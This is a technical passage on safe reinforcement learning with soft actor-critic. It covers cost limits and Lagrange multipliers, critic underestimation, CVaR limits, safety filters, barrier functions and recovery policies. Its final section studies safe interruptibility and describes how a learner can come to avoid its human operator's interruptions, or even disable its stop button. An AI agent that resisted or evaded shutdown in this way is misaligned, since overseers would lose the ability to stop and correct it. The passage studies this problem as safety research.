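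SAC's critics estimate discounted sums, so a limit on the total cost of an episode must be converted to the same scale. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) multiplies the limit by $(1-\gamma^T)/(T(1-\gamma))$, where $T$ is the length of the episode. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and episodes of 1000 steps, a limit of 25 per episode becomes a limit of 2.5 on the critic's estimate. The conversion is exact only if the expected cost is the same at every step.

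### SAC with a Lagrange multiplier

*WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) describes SAC-Lagrangian, a common way of adding a cost limit to SAC. It enforces the limit by adjusting a multiplier $\lambda$, just as SAC enforces its entropy target by adjusting the temperature $\alpha$.

The algorithm first trains a cost critic $Q_c$ on the same stored transitions as the reward critics. Its target is $c + \gamma Q'_c(s',a')$, where the current actor supplies $a'$ and $Q'_c$ is a slowly updated copy of $Q_c$. Unlike the reward target, the cost target has no entropy term.

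The actor's loss then gains a term for the estimated cost:

$$J_\pi = \mathbb{E}\left[\alpha\log\pi(a|s) - Q_r(s,a) + \lambda\, Q_c(s,a)\right]$$

Finally, the algorithm adjusts the multiplier with a step size $\eta$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left\{0,\; \lambda + \eta\left(\mathbb{E}[Q_c(s,a)] - \bar C\right)\right\}$$

Suppose that at some lean, a torque of 0.7 has a reward value of 82 and a cost value of 4, while a torque of 0.4 has values of 80 and 2. Ignoring entropy, training pushes the actor towards 0.7 when $\lambda$ is below 1 and towards 0.4 when it is above 1. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes $\lambda$ as a learned price of constraint violation.

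### Why the multiplier lags and oscillates

Li and colleagues use a step size of 0.0003 on two of their three benchmarks. If the robot starts with $\lambda = 0$ and its average cost value is 4, which is 1.5 over the limit, a plain gradient step of that size adds 0.00045 to $\lambda$. At 0.00045 per update, $\lambda$ takes about 2,200 updates, or 44 seconds, to reach 1. During that time, the robot stays over its limit because the penalty is too small to change its behaviour.

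The multiplier $\lambda$ then overshoots. It keeps rising as long as the estimated cost is above the limit, even if the policy is already improving, so it peaks just as the cost reaches the limit. Its high value pushes the cost well below the limit, $\lambda$ slowly falls, and the cost rises above the limit again. One theoretical procedure trains the policy to convergence before each change in $\lambda$. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) notes that this can take too much computation, so algorithms commonly update the policy and $\lambda$ in parallel.

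A common remedy for oscillation comes from control engineering. The basic update adjusts the multiplier using only the accumulated excess cost. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel turned this update into a PID controller by adding one term for the current excess and another for its rate of change, so the multiplier can rise at once and ease off before the cost falls to the limit. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that also estimates and compensates for disturbances, and reports less oscillation, though only in simulation. Other methods train a network to give each state its own multiplier. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this makes the oscillation worse and can penalise safe states near a hazard too heavily.

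*Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) warns that methods of this kind offer little guarantee that the policy will be safe, either during training or after convergence. In three simulated traffic scenarios with a cost limit close to zero, Li and colleagues counted between 1,570 and 1,965 collisions and departures from the road, or one every 65 to 80 seconds of simulated driving, while SAC-Lagrangian trained for 512,000 steps.

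### Why the cost critic errs towards danger

The multiplier responds to the critic's estimate, so it can't correct for a cost that the critic misses. The actor is trained to choose torques with a low estimated cost and therefore tends to choose those whose cost the critic underestimates. SAC counters the similar problem of overestimated reward by taking the smaller of two critics' estimates. For cost, the same rule would make the underestimation worse, so a cautious cost critic would take the larger estimate.

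Bootstrapping then accumulates the error. If every backup is 0.01 too low, the final estimate is 1 point too low. The robot then seems to meet its limit of 2.5 when its true cost is 3.5, so it spends 35 steps per episode beyond 15 degrees instead of the 25 steps the limit allows.

A uniform error like this is tolerable in a reward critic but not in a cost critic. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the cost estimate has to be right in absolute terms because the algorithm compares it with a fixed limit. If the true cost is just above the limit and the estimate is just below it, $\lambda$ moves in the wrong direction.

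Old data make both problems worse. Distribution shift increases the critic's errors, which gives the actor more underestimates to exploit. The multiplier's update also averages over states in the replay buffer instead of the states the current policy visits. As a result, a good policy can appear to exceed the safety limit if the buffer contains many early falls, and a recent decline in safety can go undetected if the buffer contains mostly steady balancing.

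To measure the bias, Wu and colleagues compared SAC-Lagrangian's cost estimates with the discounted costs in 100 test episodes. On both example tasks, the estimates were far too low and the policies did poorly at staying within their limits. On-policy training doesn't remove the bias entirely. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) reports the same bias in two constrained methods that are usually on-policy. To correct it, the paper's method records high-cost regions and adds an artificial cost there.

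Costs that occur rarely are especially hard to learn. On navigation tasks with scattered hazards, Li and colleagues found that critics underestimated cost early in training and that the policies exceeded their limits in both training and tests. They concluded that this underestimation was a bigger obstacle on these tasks than the way the robots explored.

The critic's errors can also make a policy too cautious. In *Handling Cost and Constraints with Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Markowitz, Silverberg and Collins (2023) trained SAC on 24 versions of such navigation tasks, with the cost subtracted from the reward. SAC usually collected rewards well only when it almost ignored the cost. Otherwise it tended to give cost more weight than their method did and often learned little. They attribute this to value errors that affect rewards and costs unequally.

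### Adding a margin for uncertainty

The method of Wu and colleagues, Conservative Augmented Lagrangian (CAL), trains several cost critics on the same data and adds a margin where they disagree:

$$Q_c^{\text{UCB}} = \text{mean}(Q_c^1,\dots,Q_c^E) + k\cdot\text{std}(Q_c^1,\dots,Q_c^E)$$

They used four critics for robots that run and six for navigation, with $k = 0.5$ on every task except one. If four critics estimate costs of 1.8, 2.2, 2.4 and 3.2, the mean of 2.4 is within the robot's limit of 2.5. Adding half the standard deviation of 0.51 raises the estimate to 2.65, so the algorithm treats the policy as over the limit.

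CAL also makes the penalty react immediately. In the actor's update, it replaces $\lambda$ with

$$\tilde\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \lambda - \kappa\left(\bar C - \mathbb{E}[Q_c^{\text{UCB}}]\right)\right\}$$

where $\kappa$ is 10 on most tasks. With $\lambda = 0.5$, an estimate of 2.65 raises the effective price to about 2 at once, and an estimate of 2.4 lowers it to zero. The policy then swings less around the limit. As more data come from that region, the critics agree more closely and the margin shrinks.

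CAL learned faster than three other off-policy methods over six random seeds, with fewer violations during training. When Wu and colleagues removed the margin, violations became much more common, and on two navigation tasks the policy never settled within the limit. Without the immediate reaction, performance fluctuated so widely that both reward and safety suffered. CAL makes 20 updates per step on most tasks. Giving the other methods more updates raised their rewards but didn't help them meet their limits.

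Wu and colleagues also tested CAL on a real advertising platform, where it bid on behalf of 47,244 advertisers to maximise their total payments while meeting each one's target return on investment. Each policy ran unchanged for a week, then trained on the stored records. In the third and fourth weeks, CAL brought in payments of 209 and 226 in normalised units, compared with 30 and 58 for SAC with the PID multiplier. CAL violated the targets at rates of 18.2 and 17.3 per cent, compared with 23.1 per cent in both weeks for SAC with the multiplier. Even CAL's violation rates would be far too high for a machine that can hurt someone.

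Like other ensembles, CAL can't detect a mistake that all its critics share. On one navigation task with rare costs, the estimate did not exceed the true cost early in training, even with the margin. CAL also seems sensitive to the kind of cost signal. For the running robots, Wu and colleagues used speed as the cost, which gives information at every step. With costs of 0 or 1, Li and colleagues found that 20 updates per step quickly made the policy too cautious, so they used one update per step.

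Li and colleagues compared CAL with their own method, COX-Q, on the traffic scenarios. COX-Q learns a distribution of costs. When the estimated cost is above the limit, it explores only in directions that it expects to lower the cost without lowering the reward. The numbers of collisions in 2,000 test drives were:

| Scenario | SAC-Lagrangian | CAL | COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 194 | 186 | 99 |
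| Intersection | 33 | 23 | 12 |
| T-junction | 55 | 36 | 21 |

At best, COX-Q had about half as many collisions as CAL, but it had more unsafe events during training in all three scenarios. Li and colleagues trained each method only once, so chance may explain some of the differences. Even COX-Q crashed in 5 per cent of overtaking tests, which the researchers attribute partly to the simulator, where other cars change lanes instantly and without signalling.

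### Limits on the worst episodes

Even with an exact cost critic, a policy can meet the limit on average and still exceed it in individual episodes. Yang and colleagues give an example with two steps and a cost limit of 1.95 per episode. At each step, moving has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, while staying still has a reward and cost of 0. A policy that moves with a probability of 0.9 at each step has an expected cost of 1.8, which is within the limit, but in 81 per cent of episodes it moves twice and incurs a cost of 2.

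Their method, Worst-Case SAC (WCSAC), limits the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of the cost, taken over the worst share $p$ of outcomes. It assumes that future cost follows a Gaussian distribution with mean $Q_c$ and variance $V_c$, which gives

$$\text{CVaR}_p = Q_c + \frac{\phi(\Phi^{-1}(p))}{p}\,\sqrt{V_c}$$

Here $\phi$ is the density of the standard Gaussian and $\Phi$ is its cumulative distribution function. For the worst tenth of outcomes, the fraction is 1.755. The algorithm uses the formula's value in place of $Q_c$ in both the actor's loss and the multiplier's update.

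Suppose the balancing robot's cost per episode is normally distributed with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 10. The worst tenth of episodes then averages $20 + 1.755 \times 10 = 37.55$. The mean cost is within a limit of 25, but the average of the worst tenth is not, and 31 per cent of episodes exceed the limit. With the same standard deviation, the mean would have to drop to 7.45 to bring the average of the worst tenth down to 25. At most a tenth of episodes could then exceed the limit, because the lowest cost in the worst tenth can't be above that group's average.

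A second network learns the variance through its own recursive equation:

$$V_c(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[(c+\gamma Q_c(s',a'))^2\right] - Q_c(s,a)^2 + \gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[V_c(s',a')\right]$$

The first two terms give the spread due to the next step, and the last adds the spread from later steps. $V_c$ measures how much the outcome varies by chance, so a rare hazard missing from the data would not increase it. CAL's margin instead reflects uncertainty in the critics' estimates. Yang and colleagues also recommend a low entropy target, or none, where safety is critical, because a more deterministic policy carries less risk of incurring cost.

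They tested the method in *WCSAC* on a navigation task with a fixed hazard and a limit of 15. Each row below covers 300 test runs, 100 for each of three seeds:

| Method | Average cost | Average cost of worst tenth | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC without a limit | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| WCSAC, worst half | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| WCSAC, worst tenth | 1.4 | 14.3 | -0.43 |

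SAC-Lagrangian met the limit on average, but almost all of its cost came from the worst tenth of runs. The other nine tenths averaged about 0.1. Its worst runs had more than twice the cost of the worst runs of SAC without a limit. WCSAC kept even the worst tenth within the limit, but its return was negative. With three seeds, a single bad policy could have produced much of the cost in SAC-Lagrangian's worst runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

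### What the Gaussian assumption hides

A Gaussian describes accidents poorly because they are rare and severe. Suppose 99 per cent of the robot's episodes have a cost of 19 and the remaining 1 per cent have a cost of 119. The mean is 20 and the standard deviation is almost 10, as before. For the worst 1 per cent of episodes, the Gaussian formula gives an average cost of about 46.5, but the true average is 119. For the worst 10 per cent, it gives 37.5, but the true average is 29. The formula therefore overestimates the cost of moderately bad episodes and greatly underestimates the cost of the worst ones.

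Later versions of WCSAC learn the quantiles of the cost distribution instead of assuming a fixed shape. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, also learn the quantiles and prove that the error in CVaR is at most $\delta/\sqrt p$, where $\delta$ is the root mean square error of the quantiles and $p$ is the fraction of worst outcomes that CVaR averages. The bound is $3.2\delta$ for the worst tenth and $10\delta$ for the worst hundredth, so the guarantee is weaker for the rarest accidents, on which the critic also has the least data.

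SL-SAC adjusts the multiplier using the costs of recent complete episodes instead of the cost critic's estimate, so the multiplier can still rise when the critic underestimates the cost. The actor still relies on the critic's estimates to find torques that lower the cost, so a high multiplier doesn't help if the critic ranks the torques wrongly. SL-SAC also adds noise to the training of its reward critics to keep them from converging on the same errors.

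### How often policies meet their limits

The navigation tests of Yang and colleagues and Wu and colleagues used Safety Gym, a benchmark from OpenAI in which simulated robots have to reach goals without touching hazards. The later Safety-Gymnasium also includes running robots with a speed limit. OmniSafe's *Off-Policy Algorithms* reports results for ten of its tasks, and Keswani and colleagues used the same ten. Both set a limit of 25 per episode. Counting the tasks on which the average cost stayed within it gives:

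| Method | OmniSafe | Keswani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| SAC with PID multiplier | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| TD3 with Lagrange multiplier | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| TD3 with PID multiplier | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| WCSAC with quantiles | – | 9 of 10 |
| SL-SAC | – | 10 of 10 |

The two sources disagree about SAC-Lagrangian partly because it adjusts its multiplier to bring the average cost to the limit, not below it, so small differences can push the average to either side. On the swimming robot, the average cost was 22.7 in one source and 26.9 in the other. In OmniSafe's results, six of the nine averages within the limit are less than one standard deviation below it. The PID multiplier met the limit no more often than the basic one in three of the four possible comparisons, so reducing oscillation isn't enough to ensure safety.

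SL-SAC's ten out of ten is the best result here, but it was reported by the method's own developers and rests on five seeds. On two tasks, the reported uncertainty extends well past the limit of 25. Like the original tests of SAC, these tests used deterministic actions, so they don't measure safety during exploration.

The safety limit reduces reward much more on some tasks than on others. In OmniSafe's results, it reduced SAC's average reward from 5,456 to 1,897 on Ant and from 11,489 to 2,834 on HalfCheetah. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because these robots earn reward for speed but incur cost when they move too fast. On the humanoid, the reward fell only from 6,040 to 5,940, since SAC without a limit had an average cost of only 41. On four of the ten tasks, SL-SAC had the highest reward among the methods that met the limit. But on one task, in which a robot circles inside a boundary,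 it earned 46.7, while TD3 with a multiplier earned 69.6 at a lower cost.

A robot can also break few safety limits because it hasn't learned its task, so its safety score means little without its reward. After a million training steps, the humanoid had broken no limits, probably because it couldn't yet run properly, so OmniSafe tripled its training time.

### What a cost limit can miss

A limit on expected cost permits severe accidents if they are rare enough. A limit on the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes (a CVaR limit) is stricter, but it also permits them if they are rarer. Suppose a collision has a cost of 1,000, everything else has a cost of zero, and both limits are 25. A policy that collides once in 50 episodes has an average cost of 20, which meets the expected-cost limit, but its worst tenth averages 200, which exceeds the CVaR limit. A policy that collides once in 500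 episodes meets both limits, because its worst tenth averages only 20.

The cost must also measure the harm that matters. The balancing robot's cost counts steps beyond 15 degrees, but a fall ends the episode and stops the count. A robot that tips past 15 degrees and falls five steps later incurs a cost of 5, while one that takes 30 steps to recover incurs 30. A policy that falls in every episode could therefore meet the limit of 25, and only the lost reward would discourage falling. The designer would have to add a cost for falling.

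Li and colleagues encountered a similar problem when they assigned collisions a higher cost than driving off the road. The car learned to leave the road rather than to avoid collisions. They went back to assigning both the same cost, which removed the incentive but meant the limit no longer reflected the difference in severity. Each harm could have its own limit and multiplier, but it would then also need its own critic and enough examples to train it. Li and colleagues also tried assigning a cost to near misses, measured by the time left before a collision. This sped up early learning but gave worse final results, perhaps because the measure covers only certain kinds of accident.

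Strict limits are hard to meet even with the right cost. If the designer assigns a cost of 1 to each fall and allows one fall in 1,000 episodes, a buffer of a million transitions from a policy that meets the limit contains about one fall, so the cost critic has almost no falls to learn from. None of the methods that Keswani and colleagues tested in a driving simulator met a limit of 0.1 collisions or other unsafe events per episode. They attribute this to unavoidable randomness in the traffic. All these limits apply to totals over many steps, so an engineer who needs to rule out a dangerous torque in a particular state has to check actions and replace unsafe ones while the robot is running.

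## Safety filters and human overrides

A policy trained with a cost limit can still propose a torque that tips the robot over. A *safety filter* checks each command before it reaches the motor, and either passes or replaces it. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides a filter into a monitor that measures the safety margin, a fallback policy that supplies a safe action, and a rule that decides when the fallback takes over.

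*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes *replacement*, which substitutes any safe action for an unsafe one the policy proposes, from *projection*, which substitutes the safe action closest to the proposal. If torques above 0.5 were unsafe and the policy proposed 0.8, projection would apply 0.5 and replacement might apply 0. A third method, *masking*, lets the policy choose only from safe actions.

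The test has to cover more than the next step. A car that is 5 metres from a wall at 10 metres per second won't hit it within a fiftieth of a second, but it may already be unable to stop. An action therefore counts as safe only if every state it could lead to is safe and has another safe action available. If the machine starts in such a state and the test never passes an unsafe action, there will always be a safe action left. The test may reject some safe actions, which reduces performance but not safety.

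### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* $h(x)$ is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of the safe region. For a machine whose state $x$ changes at the rate $f(x)+g(x)u$ under the command $u$, the filter allows only commands that satisfy

$$\nabla h(x)\cdot\left(f(x)+g(x)u\right) + \kappa\,h(x) \ge 0$$

The first term is the rate at which $h$ changes. The condition lets $h$ shrink no faster than a rate proportional to its current value, so $h$ can approach zero but never cross it. The constant $\kappa$ sets how quickly the machine may approach the edge.

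Suppose a car is a distance $d$ from a wall and moves towards it at speed $v$. The command $u$ is its acceleration, and its brakes can slow it by at most $b$. It needs a distance of $v^2/2b$ to stop, so a suitable barrier function is the distance it has to spare:

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2b}, \qquad \dot h = -v - \frac{vu}{b}$$

Putting this into the condition gives an upper limit on the acceleration:

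$$u \le b\left(\frac{\kappa h}{v} - 1\right)$$

With $b = 5$ metres per second squared, $\kappa = 1$ per second and a speed of 10 metres per second, the stopping distance is 10 metres and the limits are:

| Distance to wall (m) | Spare distance (m) | Highest permitted acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 5 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 14 | 4 | -3 |
| 10 | 0 | -5 |

If SAC outputs an acceleration of 1 at a distance of 14 metres, the filter brakes at 3 instead. With several motors, the filter must solve a small optimisation problem at every step to find the permitted command closest to SAC's output. *An Adjoint-based Neural Regulator for Real-Time Optimal Control with State Constraints* (Agboola, Tong and Inyang-Udoh, 2026) describes such a filter for SAC policies.

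In this example, full braking always satisfies the condition, because $h$ takes the strength of the brakes into account. A simpler barrier function might not. If $h$ is just the distance to the wall, acceleration doesn't affect its rate of change directly, so the filter needs a condition on the second derivative:

$$\ddot h + k_1\dot h + k_0 h \ge 0$$

With $k_1 = 2$ and $k_0 = 1$, if an obstacle appears 2 metres ahead of a car moving at 4 metres per second, the barrier condition requires the car to brake at 6 metres per second squared. The brakes can provide only 5, so no available command satisfies the condition, even though the car could stop in 1.6 metres. Agboola and colleagues note that combining barrier conditions with limits on the command can make it hard to find a permitted action.

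The guarantee also depends on an accurate model of the machine. If a wet road reduces the braking limit to 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 12.5 metres to stop from 10 metres per second. At 12 metres from the wall, the filter still calculates 2 metres to spare, and the car hits the wall at 2 metres per second even under full braking. According to Krasowski and colleagues, a hard guarantee requires a model that covers everything the real machine might do, including under disturbances. The model can be simpler than the machine, as long as it leaves out no possible danger. On a simulated pendulum and quadrotor, where they had such models, every method they tested kept the machine safe.

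Cao and colleagues report worse results for a barrier filter in their comparison of safe learning methods. Over five runs, the filter averaged 43.8 violations on a cart-pole task (balancing a pole on a moving cart), compared with 74.4 for plain SAC. But on a four-legged robot it averaged 17,502, about nine times as many as plain SAC. Adding a barrier condition to a policy therefore doesn't by itself make a machine safe, though they tested the filter as a baseline for their own method, and a more carefully designed barrier might have done better.

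### A learned recovery policy

Often nobody has equations accurate enough for a barrier function, especially when the robot has to work from camera images. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, learn the filter from examples instead. A SAC *task policy* maximises reward without considering safety, and a separate *recovery policy* takes over when a safety critic predicts too high a risk. The safety critic learns the equation

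$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) = c + (1-c)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q_{\text{risk}}(s',a')\right]$$

where $c$ is 1 if the state violates the safety constraint and 0 otherwise. The result is the probability of a future violation, discounted by how far away it is. With $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 0.9$, a certain fall has a risk of 0.59 if it is 5 steps away and only 0.12 if it is 20 steps away. At a threshold of 0.3, the recovery policy would take over 11 steps before a certain fall, which gives the balancing robot 0.22 seconds to recover.

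The method needs no model of the machine, but it needs examples of violations before training starts. Thananjeyan and colleagues collected these deliberately, for example by steering a robot towards the nearest obstacle. For a task in which a simulated arm had to pull out a block without toppling its neighbours, they used 20,000 transitions but found that 1,000 were enough. On a physical robot, someone would have to cause the first violations under controlled conditions.

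The Recovery RL paper compares its method with five other safe learning methods, all based on SAC, on six simulated tasks with ten runs each. By the paper's measure, successes divided by violations, Recovery RL did 2 to 20 times as well as the next best method. On a physical surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images, it did about three times as well, over three runs. These relative improvements don't mean that violations were rare.

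Most violations happened when the recovery policy was already in control, so the safety critic had usually detected the danger, but the recovery policy couldn't prevent the violation or took over too late. On the block task, recovery worked much better when it planned with a learned model of the dynamics than when it followed the safety critic's gradient. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that where recovery is hard to learn, the filter could call a human instead.

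### Reachability and CrossSafe

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* asks how close the machine will come to failure if it does everything it can to stay safe. Let $h(s)$ be the current safety margin, which is negative in a failure. The value of a state is the smallest margin along the best possible path:

$$V(s) = \min\left\{h(s),\; \max_a V(s')\right\}$$

For the balancing robot, the margin is 20 degrees minus the tilt. If the robot leans 12 degrees and is tipping slowly enough that the best controller can stop it at 14, the state's value is 6. If it is tipping so fast that even the best controller can't stop it before 21 degrees, the state's value is -1 and a fall is unavoidable. A filter can therefore pass any action that leads to a state with a non-negative value.

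Computing this function exactly requires a model and becomes impractical for machines with many state variables. A common alternative is to train a critic on transitions, often with SAC, where the actor learns the safest action instead of the most rewarding one. The critic's target is

$$y = (1-\gamma)h(s) + \gamma\min\left\{h(s),\; \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right\}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ makes learning easier but makes the critic too optimistic. Suppose the current margin is 8, the best value at the next state is -0.5 and $\gamma = 0.9$. The target is $0.8 - 0.45 = 0.35$, so the filter would pass the action even though failure has become unavoidable. This would happen even if the critic had learned its targets perfectly.

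*CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) used this approach, with $\gamma = 0.9$, to train a single filter for several two-armed robots. The filter's inputs are camera images with depth information and the positions and speeds of the arms' links. If the critic's value for a proposed action is below zero, a safety policy trained with SAC chooses the joint movements instead.

They tested it in simulation on five robots and five tasks, with an obstacle placed in the way. The proposals came from a conventional motion planner that didn't know about the obstacle. Each filter trained on four of the robots and was then tested on those four and on the fifth. The averages were:

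| | Collision rate | Task success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Planner without filter | 64.1% | 32.2% |
| Filter, robots used in training | 39.8% | 23.7% |
| Filter, new robot | 49.8% | 29.4% |

The filter helped, but robots still collided in 40 to 50 per cent of the tests and completed fewer tasks. The benefit also varied widely between robots. On one robot, the collision rate fell from 66.4 to 13.3 per cent when the filter had trained on it. On another, which the filter had not trained on, the rate rose from 51.6 to 56.0 per cent.

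Speed would also be a problem on real hardware. The robots acted 25 times per second, which leaves 40 milliseconds per decision, but one pass through the networks took 73 milliseconds on the graphics processor used in the tests. Tabbara and colleagues haven't yet tried the filter on a physical robot.

### What survives when the filter is learned

A barrier filter with a correct model can guarantee that the machine stays in the safe region. Recovery RL can avoid likely violations if its safety critic is correct and its recovery policy lowers the risk. An exact, undiscounted reachability function identifies every state from which failure is avoidable. When a neural network estimates the risk, only limits on the command, such as maximum torque, are certain. Any other protection depends on the critic's accuracy in dangerous states, where it has the least data.

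As with a cost critic, underestimates do the most harm. If a risky torque earns a high reward and the safety critic underestimates its risk, the filter allows it and the task policy learns to keep choosing it. Even a perfect fallback policy can't help if the monitor doesn't activate it.

Tabbara and colleagues state that their filter has no formal guarantee. They suggest calibrating the critic on separate test data, which could provide a guarantee that holds with a stated probability. This guarantee would apply only if the machine later operates in conditions like those of the calibration data.

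### Which action the replay buffer stores

A filter also changes the data SAC learns from. Suppose the balancing robot leans 15 degrees forward and the policy proposes a torque of -0.6, which would make it fall. The filter applies 0.8 instead, the lean shrinks to 13 degrees and the robot earns its one point. The replay buffer can store this outcome with the proposed torque or with the executed one. If the soft value of the new state is 78, the target is the same in both cases:

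$$y = 1 + 0.99\times 78 = 78.2$$

Suppose the critic estimates a value of 20 for a torque of -0.6 and 70 for a torque of 0.8. If the buffer stores the proposed torque, the update moves the estimate for -0.6 from 20 towards 78.2. The critic learns that the dangerous torque is harmless, but this is true only while the filter is running, and the robot will fall if an engineer later removes the filter.

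All proposals that lead to the same replacement get the same target, so the critic learns no difference between a slightly unsafe torque and a very unsafe one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this problem *action aliasing*. The actor then has no gradient to lead it out of the unsafe range, and SAC's entropy bonus pushes it to spread its proposals across that range. It may even give unsafe proposals a higher probability density than safe ones. For example, if the fallback's action has a value of 78.2 and the policy's best safe torque has a value of 78.0, then at a temperature of 0.2 the ideal policy gives each torque that triggers the fallback $e^1$, or about 2.7, times the probability density of the best safe torque.

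If the buffer stores the executed action, the update moves the estimate for 0.8 from 70 towards 78.2. The transition provides no data on -0.6, so the critic has to extrapolate its value. SAC normally corrects an extrapolation error by trying the action, but the filter prevents this. If the estimate for -0.6 drifts up to 90, the actor will keep proposing that action and the filter will keep replacing it. Bootstrapping also spreads the error to earlier states.

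Thananjeyan and colleagues avoid both problems by storing the proposed and executed actions for different purposes. The task policy learns from its proposed actions because it has to learn what happens when the filter is running. The safety critic learns from the executed actions. When the researchers trained the task policy on the executed actions instead, it rarely completed the block task. This is direct evidence for storing the proposed actions, though it comes from one simulated task.

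Training the safety critic on stored proposals would be dangerous. Suppose it estimates a risk of 0.5 for a proposed torque of -0.6, and the robot's risk after the replacement is 0.1. The target for -0.6 would be $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$. Repeated updates would lower the estimate below the threshold of 0.3, and the filter would then allow that torque. Storing executed actions prevents this, but provides no new data on the torques the filter blocks. The safety critic has to learn about these mainly from the violations collected beforehand. In line with this, Recovery RL did much worse without training on those data, but only somewhat worse when its safety critic and recovery policy were not updated during operation.

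A penalty for triggering the filter discourages the task policy from making unsafe proposals. In the example, a 5-point penalty lowers the target for -0.6 to 73.2. Krasowski and colleagues found that such a penalty improved training. However, a fixed penalty is the same for every unsafe proposal, so it doesn't show the actor which way to move within the unsafe range.

Sudden switches to a fallback can also disrupt training. In one of Cao and colleagues' experiments, SAC had to balance a pole while holding the cart at a target position, and the fallback controller always steered towards the centre. When the target was 10 or 20 centimetres from the centre, the fallback often worked against the task. The critic's loss rose sharply, and the filter's activity stopped declining after about 20,000 steps. Cao and colleagues suspect that the frequent interventions caused extrapolation errors.

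Their method, AutoSafe, mixes the two actions instead of switching between them:

$$\tilde a = (1-\lambda)\,a + \lambda\,a_{\text{safe}}$$

The weight $\lambda$ rises smoothly from 0 well inside the safe region to 1 at its edge. SAC trains on the mixed action, so the actor still receives a gradient until the fallback has full control. AutoSafe had no violations in five runs on each of four simulated tasks. On a quadrotor, its average return was 741, compared with 17.5 for a filter that switched abruptly. AutoSafe makes learning smoother, but it still needs a fallback controller and a monitor designed from a model.

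The fallback must also be able to take full control. *A Hybrid End-to-End and Modular Control Architecture Toward Safe Vehicle Lateral Control* (Tatari, 2026) combines SAC with a model-based steering controller in fixed proportions of about 92 and 8 per cent. If SAC steers fully in the wrong direction, at 0.4 radians, and the model-based controller steers fully in the right direction, the car still steers 0.34 radians the wrong way. Tatari notes that the design guarantees that the steering angle stays within its limit but can't prevent every loss of control.

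### Learning when a human interrupts

A person with a stop button can also act as a filter, and the learner may adapt to the person's interventions in unwanted ways. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) give the example of a warehouse robot that earns 1 point for carrying in boxes from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes inside. It rains half the time, and then a person shuts the robot down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. If the robot treats these shutdowns as part of the task, outdoor work is worth only 0.5 points on average, so the robot learns to stay inside. A robot that could disable its stop button might learn to do that instead.

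They call a learner *safely interruptible* if, despite repeated interruptions, it learns to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Their main results concern two classic algorithms that differ in the next action used in the target:

$$\text{Q-learning:}\quad r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa:}\quad r+\gamma Q(s',a_{\text{next}})$$

Q-learning updates its value estimates using the next action with the highest estimated value. Sarsa uses the action that the agent actually takes next, even if a person forced that action. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions and that Sarsa isn't.

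Their counterexample uses a discount factor of 0.5. An agent can stay where it is and earn 0.9 points per step, for a discounted total of 1.8. It can also follow a route that earns 1 point per step, for a discounted total of 2, but passes through a state where a person may force it to take an action that earns nothing. If the person does this at least half the time, the second route is worth at most 1.75, so Sarsa learns to avoid it. Q-learning still values it at 2. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its target uses an action sampled from its own policy instead of the forced one.

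SAC already computes its targets this way, by sampling the next action from the current actor, but it also has to store the executed action. If the buffer records "drive on" together with the result of an emergency stop, the critic learns that driving on leads to a stop, just as the warehouse robot learned to avoid the rain. Recording the proposed action helped Recovery RL's task policy work with its filter, but here it could teach a robot to avoid its operator. Orseau and Armstrong warn that leaving interrupted episodes out of the data is also likely to bias learning.

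SAC doesn't meet the conditions of the theorem for Q-learning, which include:

- **Finite states and actions.** The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, which is impossible with real-valued torques. Like SAC's own convergence theorem, the proof also assumes a table instead of neural networks.
- **Shrinking learning rates.** The size of the updates must decrease towards zero in a prescribed way. SAC normally uses a constant step size.
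- **A policy that becomes greedy.** The agent must eventually choose the action with the highest value. SAC keeps some randomness to meet its entropy target.
- **No irreversible damage.** The agent must be able to reach every state from every other state, but a robot that breaks in a fall can't.

SAC also trains a separate actor, and Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether methods that search directly for a policy can easily be made safely interruptible. Their result therefore suggests, but does not prove, that SAC can learn without avoiding interruptions.

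The theorem also requires the agent to keep exploring the situations in which people interrupt it, so an interruption must sometimes fail, which conflicts with the purpose of a stop button. Under one schedule that satisfies the theorem, the chance of failure at step $t$ can be $1/\log t$, which is still 7 per cent after a million steps. This may be acceptable if the robot would only get wet, but not if it could fall down a staircase.

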